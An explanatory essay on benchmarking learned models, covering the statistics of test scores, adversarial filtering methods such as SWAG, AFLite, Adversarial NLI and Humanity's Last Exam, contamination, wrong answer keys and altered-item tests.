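# Adversarial benchmarks for learned models and the limits of finite testing

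## What a test score says about a learned model

A learned model is a program that engineers fit to data instead of writing out its rules. For example, nobody knows how to write rules that separate every sloppy handwritten 4 from every sloppy 9, so engineers start with a general formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. They run it on thousands of images whose digits they already know and adjust the weights slightly after each mistake, until mistakes become rare. Engineers use versions of this procedure to build image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. Nobody can tell what the program will do with the next image by reading its millions of weights, so people have to test it.

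Researchers mostly test learned models with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. An adversarial test is harsher because people selected, altered or searched for its items expecting models to fail them. Both kinds of test contain finitely many items, while the inputs a model may receive in use are practically endless. Determining how much the tested items can establish about the untested ones is partly an experimental problem and partly a mathematical one.

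### How researchers make and score a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to name the digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images the model names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers treat the benchmark as solved.

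The benchmark splits its data into a training set and a test set. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt states the rule for model builders in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set." Only the test set counts for the ranking. Without the split, a program could store the training images and their digits in a table, score perfectly, and fail on every new image.

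Benchmarks for language models follow the same plan with more elaborate items. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, consists of 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source code repositories. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks are new, and each has a hand-written program that tests what the finished code does, regardless of how it is written. Each agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) goes through the whole suite four times, and its score is the share of task attempts that pass.

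### From the score to an error rate

Write f for the model, x₁, …, xₙ for the test items and y₁, …, yₙ for their correct answers. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be 0 if the model's answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The measured error is then the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

A model that misses 50 of 1,000 items has a measured error of 5%. That is a fact about those 1,000 items. Usually people want to know something else, the expected error

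R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is a fresh item, with correct answer Y, from the test distribution, meaning the probability distribution from which the test's makers drew their items. With right-or-wrong scoring, R(f) is the probability that the model errs on such a draw. This is its average-case error, and it always belongs to some stated distribution.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the measured error is a valid estimate of the expected error. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. If the first two conditions hold, a statistician can use the number of items to bound the likely gap between the two errors. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, and a larger model needs no more test items than a smaller one.

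*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that a single accuracy figure tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because the benchmark's questions were chosen partly by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

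Even generalized accuracy concerns only questions of the same sort. NIST runs a testing programme that seals its data off from model developers, yet its *FAQs* warn that nobody should expect similar results on new data and tasks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He notes that in the image benchmarks of the 2010s, the ranking of models replicated to a surprising degree from one dataset to another, but their accuracies did not, even between similar datasets. So a score can be a decent guide to which of two models is better and still a poor guide to how often either will be wrong on another dataset.

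### Average case and worst case

Even if a tester knew the average-case error exactly, they would not know whether a particular answer was correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he must still decide whether to trust this answer.

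The 90% is a statement about a lottery over questions. Bob has one question, and if it belongs to a kind that the model always gets wrong, then the 90% is true and of no use to him. What he would like is a worst-case guarantee, one that holds for every input in a stated set. Written out, the two statements differ in where the input comes from:

- Average case: for X drawn from a stated distribution, the probability that f(X) is correct is at least α.
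- Worst case: for every x in a stated set, f(x) is correct.

A held-out test supports only claims about a model's average performance. To support a claim about its worst-case performance, a tester would have to run every input the claim covers or know how the model's behaviour on tested inputs constrains its behaviour on untested ones.

An average score also doesn't show the pattern of the mistakes. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task consists of questions about small tables, and the other of judgements on whether an argument is logically valid. Results on any single table question were fairly consistent, but some table questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, results on the same question varied more. Asking again might well help a user with a logic question,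 but would probably help less with a hard table question.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a component that got a perfect test score but gave wrong answers in use. The researchers trained small components to answer yes-or-no questions about pairs of people by following chains of statements, repeating the same computation in loops. One component was right on all 3,000 random test cases when it ran until its answer settled. In use, the language model takes the output from an earlier loop, and at that point the component was wrong on chains of four or more statements. A proof check rejected the component because the check accounted for the number of loops, which a test of the settled component cannot do.

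The researchers proved that 23 other components give the right answers at every size, provided that the statements contain no cycle. Measurements up to some largest size could not have shown this. But the proofs don't cover how accurately the language model turns text into the component's input, which the researchers could again only measure.

### Three ways to make a test adversarial

A tester can choose test items deliberately instead of drawing them at random. One way is to run some models over a pool of items and keep the items they get wrong. A model used to select items this way is a filter model. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, has a subset of this kind called HARD. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as 51 tasks that at least two of five reference model families failed, after ambiguous tasks were removed, and gives results on it separately from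 those on the original 731 public tasks.

Another way is to use an altered variant, which is a known item changed so that the testers still know the correct answer but the model can't recall it from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a set of 89 DeepSWE tasks with changed requirements or starting code, and new reference solutions and tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

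The tester can also search for a failure by running the model on one input after another, using each answer to choose the next input, until the model fails. Each run is a query. A black-box tester can only make queries, while a white-box tester can also see the weights and may be able to calculate from them where a failure is likely.

The items of an adversarial test are chosen to make the model fail, so they are no longer independent draws from the distribution the tester started with. A score of 40% on such a test therefore does not imply a 60% error rate in use. The test does identify particular failures, and a single wrong answer refutes a worst-case guarantee, however good the average. A search that finds no failures does not prove the guarantee, because it may have missed inputs on which the model fails.

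### How a score can rise without accuracy

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and some reached top benchmark scores. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis showing that these models were often detecting artefacts of particular hospitals, such as the presence of medical devices. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer on the test items but not in general, is called a shortcut. If the training and test images come from the same hospitals, the shortcut works on both, and a held-out test will not reveal it.

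Competition adds two more ways a score can overstate a model's ability. The first is contamination, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls benchleaking, where a model's training data includes a benchmark's own test items, answers or hidden grading rules. The second is test-targeted training, or benchmaxxing, which aims at one benchmark's format or kind of task without using its test items. A developer might generate thousands of similar exercises or tune the model to whatever the grading program rewards. Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder than a better one. Biecek and colleagues cite the general principle, Goodhart's law, in its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

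Contamination makes the test items depend on the model's training, so the measured error is no longer a valid estimate of anything beyond the leaked items. Test-targeted training can leave the items independent of the model. The score may then be a good estimate of average-case error on the test distribution, but it is a mistake to read it as a sign of some broader ability, such as skill at programming.

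Contamination and too much targeted practice also leave different traces. A model with too much targeted practice does well on the benchmark and worse on altered variants of it. Contamination can cause the same drop, but a contaminated model may also reproduce test items that nobody gave it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows one reproducing a programming problem from a well-known test, including the original's misspelling "examble". Sealed test data, like NIST's, makes contamination much less likely, but it doesn't stop a model from relying on shortcuts, and an average score on it doesn't guarantee that the model will be right in any particular case.

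### A multiplier that fails on round numbers

An invented example shows the gap between average and worst case. Suppose a learned model multiplies pairs of 64-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1) modulo 2⁶⁴, so the correct answer is the remainder of the product after division by 2⁶⁴. The model errs exactly when the first factor is divisible by 2¹⁷, or 131,072, which means the factor ends in at least seventeen zeros in binary. The second factor doesn't matter, so the model gets 3 × 131,072 right and 131,072 × 3 wrong.

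Real learned multipliers can be much less accurate than the invented one. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) describes small networks that were trained on numbers of only four and five bits and got 239 of 514 held-out products right. Almost any random test would reveal such a model's errors. The invented multiplier represents the harder case, in which a model is so accurate on average that its average score is no longer informative.

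If both factors are drawn uniformly at random, only one pair in 131,072 triggers the fault. A benchmark of a few thousand such pairs will probably miss it and give the multiplier a perfect score. That score is still an accurate estimate of the average-case error on this distribution, which is below a thousandth of a percent.

A tester who thinks in binary might try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on as the first factor. The first seventeen answers are right and the eighteenth, for 131,072, is wrong. Starting with 0 would have revealed the fault in one query, because zero is also divisible by 131,072. A tester who thinks in decimal and tries powers of ten would not see a failure until 10¹⁷. Trying round numbers works in binary because the tester's idea of "round" happens to match the fault.

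How much the fault matters depends on where people use the model. Computer memory comes in blocks whose sizes are powers of two. A program that always passes a whole number of mebibytes, counted in bytes, as the first factor will pass a multiple of 2²⁰ every time, and every answer will be wrong. The same weights have an error rate of 0.0008% on one distribution and 100% on another. (Multiplication has a special structure that allows a user to repair this particular model, but most tasks are not so obliging.)

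Understanding such a multiplier, if someone built one, would take several kinds of evidence. In a test-building experiment, researchers score the same model on tests with different items, which could show that round binary numbers expose a fault that random pairs miss. To find the cause of the fault, they would need a training experiment in which the models differ only in the share of round numbers in their training data, though the result might not carry over to much larger models. Auditors examine a model that a developer has already released, often without access to the training data, so they can document a failure but may have to infer its cause. Certifying the multiplier means establishing a stated property with a stated bound on the chance of being wrong, which requires a theorem as well as test results. A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody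 has built yet, but someone still has to check that the multiplier meets those assumptions.

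## Tests built from the items that models get wrong

Models needed about 15 years to reach near-human scores on MNIST, the digit benchmark, and about seven to pass people on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They matched people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) responded to this trend in *Adversarial NLI* by having a current model try the items and keeping the ones it got wrong. Such a test is certain to be hard for that model, but researchers have disagreed since at least 2021 about what else it measures.

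### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG* and called it adversarial filtering. SWAG is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question gives the caption "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" and the start of the next caption, "She". The model must pick one of four endings, and the correct one is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

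The right ending usually comes from the real caption, but somebody has to supply the wrong ones. When people write them, they leave traces of style, such as a favourite word or a typical length, and a model can use these as a shortcut. So the researchers had a machine write the wrong endings and then filtered them:

1. A language model writes 1,023 candidate endings for each question.
2. The researchers split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train a group of small classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones.
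3. In the test part, they swap out wrong endings that the classifiers recognised easily and put in candidates that the classifiers rate as more realistic.
4. They repeat this with a new random split until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near the level of guessing. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) then checked the questions. People answered 88% correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60%.

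Within months BERT, a new language model from Google, scored over 86%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on the endings without the captions, and it still got 74.8% right. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it got 60.4%, where guessing gives 25%. So BERT had largely learned to tell machine-written endings from human ones, using traces that the small classifiers had been unable to detect and filter out.

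A better filter model would not have made SWAG hard for BERT either, because a filter can only choose among the endings it is given. When the researchers filtered SWAG's generated endings with BERT itself, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the old language model that generated them wrote so unlike a person. With endings from GPT, a newer model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

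For HellaSwag the researchers therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. They used two-sentence endings for WikiHow, which were long enough for people to notice nonsense that BERT often missed. On the finished 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. BERT-Large was still the best model they tested, even though it had filtered the endings. HellaSwag lasted longer than its predecessor, but in 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4, about level with people.

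### AFLite

Filtering wrong endings requires a model that can generate thousands of them. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a procedure that needs less computation and deletes whole questions instead. The paper's questions follow an older type of puzzle about what a word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase.

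Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and other crowdworkers approved about 53,000. The researchers trained a language model called RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and discarded the 6,000. They then used RoBERTa to convert every remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. AFLite works on the embeddings:

1. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the right answer from the embedding, and test it on the rest.
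2. Do this 64 times with new random picks.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of the classifiers' predictions for it that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided that they score at least 0.75, and start again. Stop when fewer than 500 qualify.

A linear classifier has no common sense, so if it keeps getting a question right after training only on other questions, the question's embedding probably contains a clue to the answer. In one deleted pair, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can get both versions right by matching the pleasant adjective to the toy the monkey liked.

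AFLite left 12,282 questions. People got 94.0% right and the best model 79.1%. (GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023.)

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to other benchmarks, including SNLI, a natural language inference test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. This drop alone doesn't prove that shortcuts had inflated the old score, since deleting easy questions lowers any score.

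A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained one model on all 550,000 SNLI items and another on the 182,000 left after AFLite filtering. They tested both on trick pairs in which the second sentence is a fragment of the first but doesn't follow from it. The model trained on the filtered items got 46.3% right, and the model trained on all the items got 28.2%. On a few other tests, the model trained on the full data did slightly better, so AFLite seems to have removed some useful examples along with some real shortcuts.

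### People who write until the model fails

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues replaced the algorithm with people. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a sentence to fit. The model immediately predicted a label. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the sentence, and a third settled disagreements. One passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model incorrectly labeled the sentence as true.

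After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new material and started again. Three rounds produced about 169,000 items, including 3,200 in the test sets. The workers had to try harder as the models improved, and the share of examples with a confirmed model error fell from 18% in round one to between 8% and 9% in the later rounds.

The test scores show how being the filter affects a model's accuracy. BERT was the filter in round one, and RoBERTa models with some extra training data were the filters in rounds two and three. The table gives accuracy for a BERT and a RoBERTa trained only on ordinary inference data, on a test where guessing gives 33%.

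| Model | SNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scored zero on round one because the test set consisted of items it had gotten wrong. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on SNLI and much higher on round one, but lower on the rounds whose items were selected because RoBERTa models got them wrong.

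In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this way of collecting items into a public website, which opened with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Across nearly 268,000 examples, the models made confirmed errors on 33% to 44%, depending on the task. For hate speech, trained analysts ran four rounds against a model that the researchers retrained after each one, and the final model scored 94% on a separate diagnostic test. *Dynatask* (2022) described software for setting up such a benchmark for any task on the same platform.

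### Luck and wrong answer keys

BERT gives the same answer every time, so it would score zero again if retested on the same items. Chatbots' answers usually vary between attempts, which makes their scores on filtered items easy to misread.

Suppose a model solves every item in a pool with probability 80%, and its attempts are independent. A tester runs it once on 1,000 items and keeps the 200 or so that it fails. By construction, the model's recorded score on the kept items is 0%. On a retest it solves about 160 of the 200, or 80%, because the kept items are no harder than the rest of the pool and the model failed them by chance. If the tester published the 0% next to a rival's fresh score of 70%, the rival would appear far ahead even though it is the weaker model.

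Real items differ in difficulty. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given item. A single attempt keeps the item with probability 1 − p, so the expected retest score on the kept items is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

where E is the average over the original pool. If p is 0.8 for every item, this gives 80%. Now take a model that always solves 70% of the items, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is also 80%, and the filter also keeps about 200 items, but its retest score is only 25%. A single attempt per item can't distinguish these two models. A second attempt can, and it costs little compared with collecting the items.

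Wrong answer keys are a worse problem, because a retest doesn't reveal them. Suppose that 3% of a pool of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and that the filter model solves 90% of the 970 sound items but is marked wrong on all 30 miskeyed ones. The filter keeps those 30 items and the 97 sound ones that the model fails, so about 24% of the remaining items have wrong keys. A model that never makes a mistake would score only about 76%.

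In general, if e is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the filter model's accuracy on sound items, the share of wrong keys in the kept set is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With the same 3% of wrong keys, about 6% of the kept items are miskeyed if the filter model solves half the sound items, and about 76% are if it solves 99% of them. The share of bad items therefore rises as the filter model improves, even if the question writers are as careful as before. Human review after filtering helps, but the reviewers must catch most of the errors. If they removed two thirds of the 30 miskeyed items in the example, more than 9% of the remaining items would still be miskeyed.

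### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), a set of difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Specialists in many subjects submitted questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Before review, the submission system tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers then cut these to a final 2,500.

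In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that scores were low partly by design, and they attributed the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, as in the 80% example. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools may account for some of the rise, but in under two years a model could answer most of the questions on a test that specialists wrote to defeat every leading model.

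By then people had also begun to dispute the answers. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) that published research conflicted with about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse partly blamed the review rules, which didn't require reviewers to check a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers ran their own review and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of answers in a biology, chemistry and health sample, and with about 15% in the whole public set.

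The arithmetic above makes rates like these less surprising. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and the models failed all of them, wrong keys would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. Nobody knows the real share among the submissions, so this only shows that a fairly careful group of authors could have produced the problem. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score about 85%, so Claude Fable 5.2, at 74.2%, has less room to improve than it appears to.

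The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on it. The 74.2% came from a different model on a different set of questions, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much the refinement changed.

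### What changes with the filter model

The reversal between BERT and RoBERTa involves only two models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite to filter the evaluation items of four language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

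Stronger filter models generally made harder sets. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered items of MNLI, an inference benchmark. None scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing would score about 33%. But the models' ranking changed with the filter, and almost every model fell several places when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model. No model rose in rank on a set that it had filtered.

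Some of this instability is noise. When 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places in the ranking. The researchers raise this possibility, and it makes the result weaker evidence against filtering itself. But a test on which every model scores near chance still can't show which model is better.

Five crowdworkers had labelled each item in the two inference benchmarks, so Phang and colleagues could also measure agreement on the items that survived. Agreement fell as the filter models got stronger. The surviving items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the data don't show which. But the drop in agreement is roughly what the wrong-key calculation predicts, and it means that comparisons between models depend heavily on items that people disagree about. In the published version of the study, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a method that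 alters existing items. They found that it also made harder sets, and they advised researchers to "tread carefully".

Test sets that people write against a model showed a milder form of the same problem. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the 18 models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-Large, the filter model, scored clearly below chance. Only the largest models from a newer family, DeBERTa, scored above chance.

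### Whether failure is a good reason to keep an item

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach. They write that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and they give two main reasons. First, filtering removes items that test skills the filter model already has, even if the task requires those skills. Second, a new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the filter model instead of fewer, because the test lacks the items that would expose its errors. They imagine a developer who avoids the filter model's training data so that the new model will make different mistakes.

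The invented multiplier from the previous section shows how badly such a test can misrank models. A test made of its failures contains only pairs whose first factor is a multiple of 131,072. A second multiplier that fails only when the first factor is odd is wrong on half of all random pairs, while the first multiplier is almost never wrong. But every multiple of 131,072 is even, so the second multiplier scores 100% on the filtered test and the first multiplier scores 0%.

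Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with better coverage, cleaner labels and enough items. They recognise that collecting enough items is expensive. By their estimate, detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. This is also the best practical argument for hard items, since a small test can separate good models only if they still get a fair number of items wrong.

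Kiela and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same month, answer several objections of this sort without responding to Bowman and Dahl directly. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that will deal with people in critical settings. They accept that items written against a model may be unnatural, and recommend testing on ordinary data as well. To keep a test from depending on one filter model, they suggest using several with different designs and scoring new models on the items from every round. They acknowledge that an adversarial item costs more, about $1.00 against $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary one, and hope that the tests will last long enough to justify the expense. They concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet in the filter, and that there is no guarantee that today's models are a good enough substitute.

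Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark, and Kiela and colleagues want ordinary data alongside adversarial items. They still disagree about whether ordinary or adversarial items should decide how models are ranked. The objection to ranking by adversarial items seems right, because failures collected from one model show where that model is weak but are a poor basis for comparing it with another.

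### Selecting against several models

A test can use several filter models to avoid depending on one, as Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro's HARD subset of coding tasks did. More recent methods generate new items while the models respond.

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each question in an existing benchmark to make it harder. GPT-4o describes the skill that the question tests, writes five new versions, and checks that their answers are right. Three models from a pool of six then try the new versions, and the procedure keeps the versions on which they do worst on average as examples for the next round. There are three rounds, and the choice of models rotates so that all six take part about equally often.

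On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 74.1% to 26.4% when three models together guided each rewrite, and to 41.3% when a single model did. Experts checked 100 of the rewritten questions and judged 96 of them correct. The best model missed about 41% of the rewritten questions, so if 4% were flawed and it was always marked wrong on those, they caused about a tenth of its errors.

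The new questions separate the models less well than the originals did, despite the claim that they do this better. Liu and colleagues measure separability as the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. It fell from 15.2 to 12.2 percentage points on GSM8K and also fell on the other two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also report improved "fairness", meaning that failures are spread evenly over the models. But they define fairness as 100% minus separability, so one can improve only if the other gets worse. The same six models guided the rewriting and received the scores, so it is unclear how a model that did not guide the rewriting would do.

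In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use one model in three roles. The teacher writes a passage with a flaw, such as a sentence that breaks the argument, the student looks for the flaw, and the orchestrator checks that the problem is fair. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder problem, and this repeats until the student fails or reaches a limit. The researchers made four such tests, each with a different model in all three roles, so each test still has only one filter model.

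GPT-4o solved 94% of the first drafts in its own test and 72% of the final problems. The 72% is high for problems chosen largely because GPT-4o had just failed them. It is partly explained by the problems that GPT-4o was still solving when the limit was reached, but luck, as in the 80% example, probably contributed too.

When the researchers left out the orchestrator, GPT-4o's score dropped further, to 68%, but this may reflect flawed problems rather than a harder test. Acting as a reviewer, GPT-4o approved 87% of the problems made with the orchestrator and only 38% of those made without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 100% and 99% of the same two sets, so a language model's approval is weak evidence that a problem is sound.

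Adding filter models doesn't solve the wrong-key problem either, and can make it worse. In the earlier example, one filter model left 97 sound items and 30 miskeyed ones. If an item were kept only when three such models all got it wrong, and their errors on sound items were independent, only about one sound item would survive. Real models share many weaknesses, so they would remove fewer sound items than this, but they would still remove some. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that combining filter models would not stop AFLite from favouring items on which people disagree, because every filter model they tried had favoured such items.

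### Requiring that people can answer

A tester can't tell hard items from broken ones by models' failures alone, and so needs other evidence that the items have right answers. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) use human answers as that evidence. Their measure, AdvScore, is high for a question that skilled people get right and models get wrong. They calculated it from 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten language models.

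AdvScore uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each person or model i has a skill βᵢ, and each question j has a difficulty θⱼ and a discrimination γⱼ. The chance of a right answer is

P(i answers j correctly) = σ(γⱼ · (βᵢ − θⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Someone whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises steeply with skill when γⱼ is large, but hardly changes when γⱼ is near zero, as is typical of ambiguous questions. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the American state or the country, so knowing more geography doesn't help.

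After fitting these numbers to the responses, the researchers calculate

AdvScoreⱼ = μⱼ / (1 + δⱼ) · (1 + κⱼ).

Here μⱼ is the predicted success rate of skilled people minus that of skilled models. δⱼ measures how much the predicted success rates of the most skilled people vary, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. The bonus κⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the question's discrimination. If skilled people have a 70% chance and skilled models 50%, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.6, the score is 0.2 / 1.1 × 1.6, or about 0.29. If the answer key is wrong, people and models both appear to fail, so μⱼ and the score are close to zero, whereas an ordinary filter would keep the question.

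Sung and colleagues compared four question sets designed to be adversarial. FM2, a fact-checking set, and Bamboogle, whose questions take two steps to answer, turned out to be easier for models than for people, scoring −0.07 and −0.21 respectively. TrickMe, a trivia set, scored 0.13, and its score had dropped sharply since 2020 as newer models entered the comparison. The researchers' own set, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31. Trivia writers composed 399 questions for it while watching how models responded, and editors and players cut these to 182. One question was to name the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. A person answered Putin, but GPT-4 named only the country, Russia.

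AdvQA leads partly because the researchers designed AdvScore and the dataset together and rewarded question writers for high scores. The decline of the older datasets is more informative because it shows that a test can still be called adversarial long after models have overtaken people on it. AdvScore also requires people who can answer the questions. A few good quiz teams are enough for trivia, but collecting enough human answers would be much harder for Humanity's Last Exam, where a question may have only a few dozen competent readers in the world. A wrong answer key is also most likely to go unnoticed on such questions.

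## Tests that change a known case or search for a failure

Testers can ask people to answer hard questions to find out whether the questions have right answers, but it takes less work to alter items whose answers the testers already know. For example, the invented multiplier gets 3 × 131,072 right but gives a different answer for 131,072 × 3. Swapping the factors can't change the product, so a tester can recognize the error without doing any arithmetic.

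That tester happened to start with a useful pair. Swapping the factors exposes the fault only if exactly one of them is a multiple of 131,072, which is true of about one random pair in 65,536. Altered variants therefore work best when testers already suspect a specific problem, such as a model having memorised a benchmark. Testers who don't can have a program search for failures instead.

### What a drop between paired scores can mean

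Suppose a school mathematics benchmark includes a question about the total price of three pens at $4 each, and a model has memorised the answer, 12. If the testers change the price to $5, the right answer becomes 15, but a model relying on the memorised answer still outputs 12. The testers run the model on both versions of every item. If it scores lower on the altered ones, it may have memorised the originals.

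There are duller explanations, and noise is the easiest to check. Let n be the number of items, b the number that the model gets right in the original version and wrong in the altered one, and c the number that go the other way. Then

drop = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Readers can't judge a drop in a model's score unless the testers publish results item by item. A model that loses 20 of 100 items and gains 6 drops 14 points with a standard error of 4.9 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that loses 45 and gains 31 also drops 14 points, but the standard error is 8.6 points, and luck is quite possible.

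The altered items may also be harder. Changing the price to $4.85 makes the sum harder even for a model that has never seen the question. Testers can check for this by giving both versions to people, or to a model trained before the benchmark existed. If the older model loses 3 points and the suspected one loses 15, difficulty probably accounts for about 3 of the 15. This assumes the change is equally hard for both models, which may not be true if one is much weaker.

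Some changes make the right answer unclear. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims from fact-checking sites, changed the numbers so that the claims should count as false, and asked models to judge them against written evidence. GPT-5 rejected 86% of claims with a different number written out in words, but only 20% of claims with the number replaced by # signs. The lower figure is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because a claim that a company earned "#######" dollars is incomplete, and a reader who finds the rest of it in the evidence could reasonably call it true.

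A model can also score higher on altered claims without reasoning better about them. GPT-5 accepted 76% of the original true claims and rejected 89% of those in which a random number had replaced the real one. A tendency to answer "false" could produce this gap, because all the original claims were true and all the altered ones were false. The two sets of claims also don't fully match, since there were 260 originals and at most 213 altered versions of each kind. Counting an item as solved only if the model gets both versions right would remove the advantage of favoring one answer.

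### Contrast sets, GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) used this stricter count in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on ten language datasets edited test items by hand, usually making small changes in wording that reversed the answer. They might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one by rewriting a few phrases. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right 77.8% of the time. People scored about 94% on each set, so the edits had not made the task noticeably harder for them.

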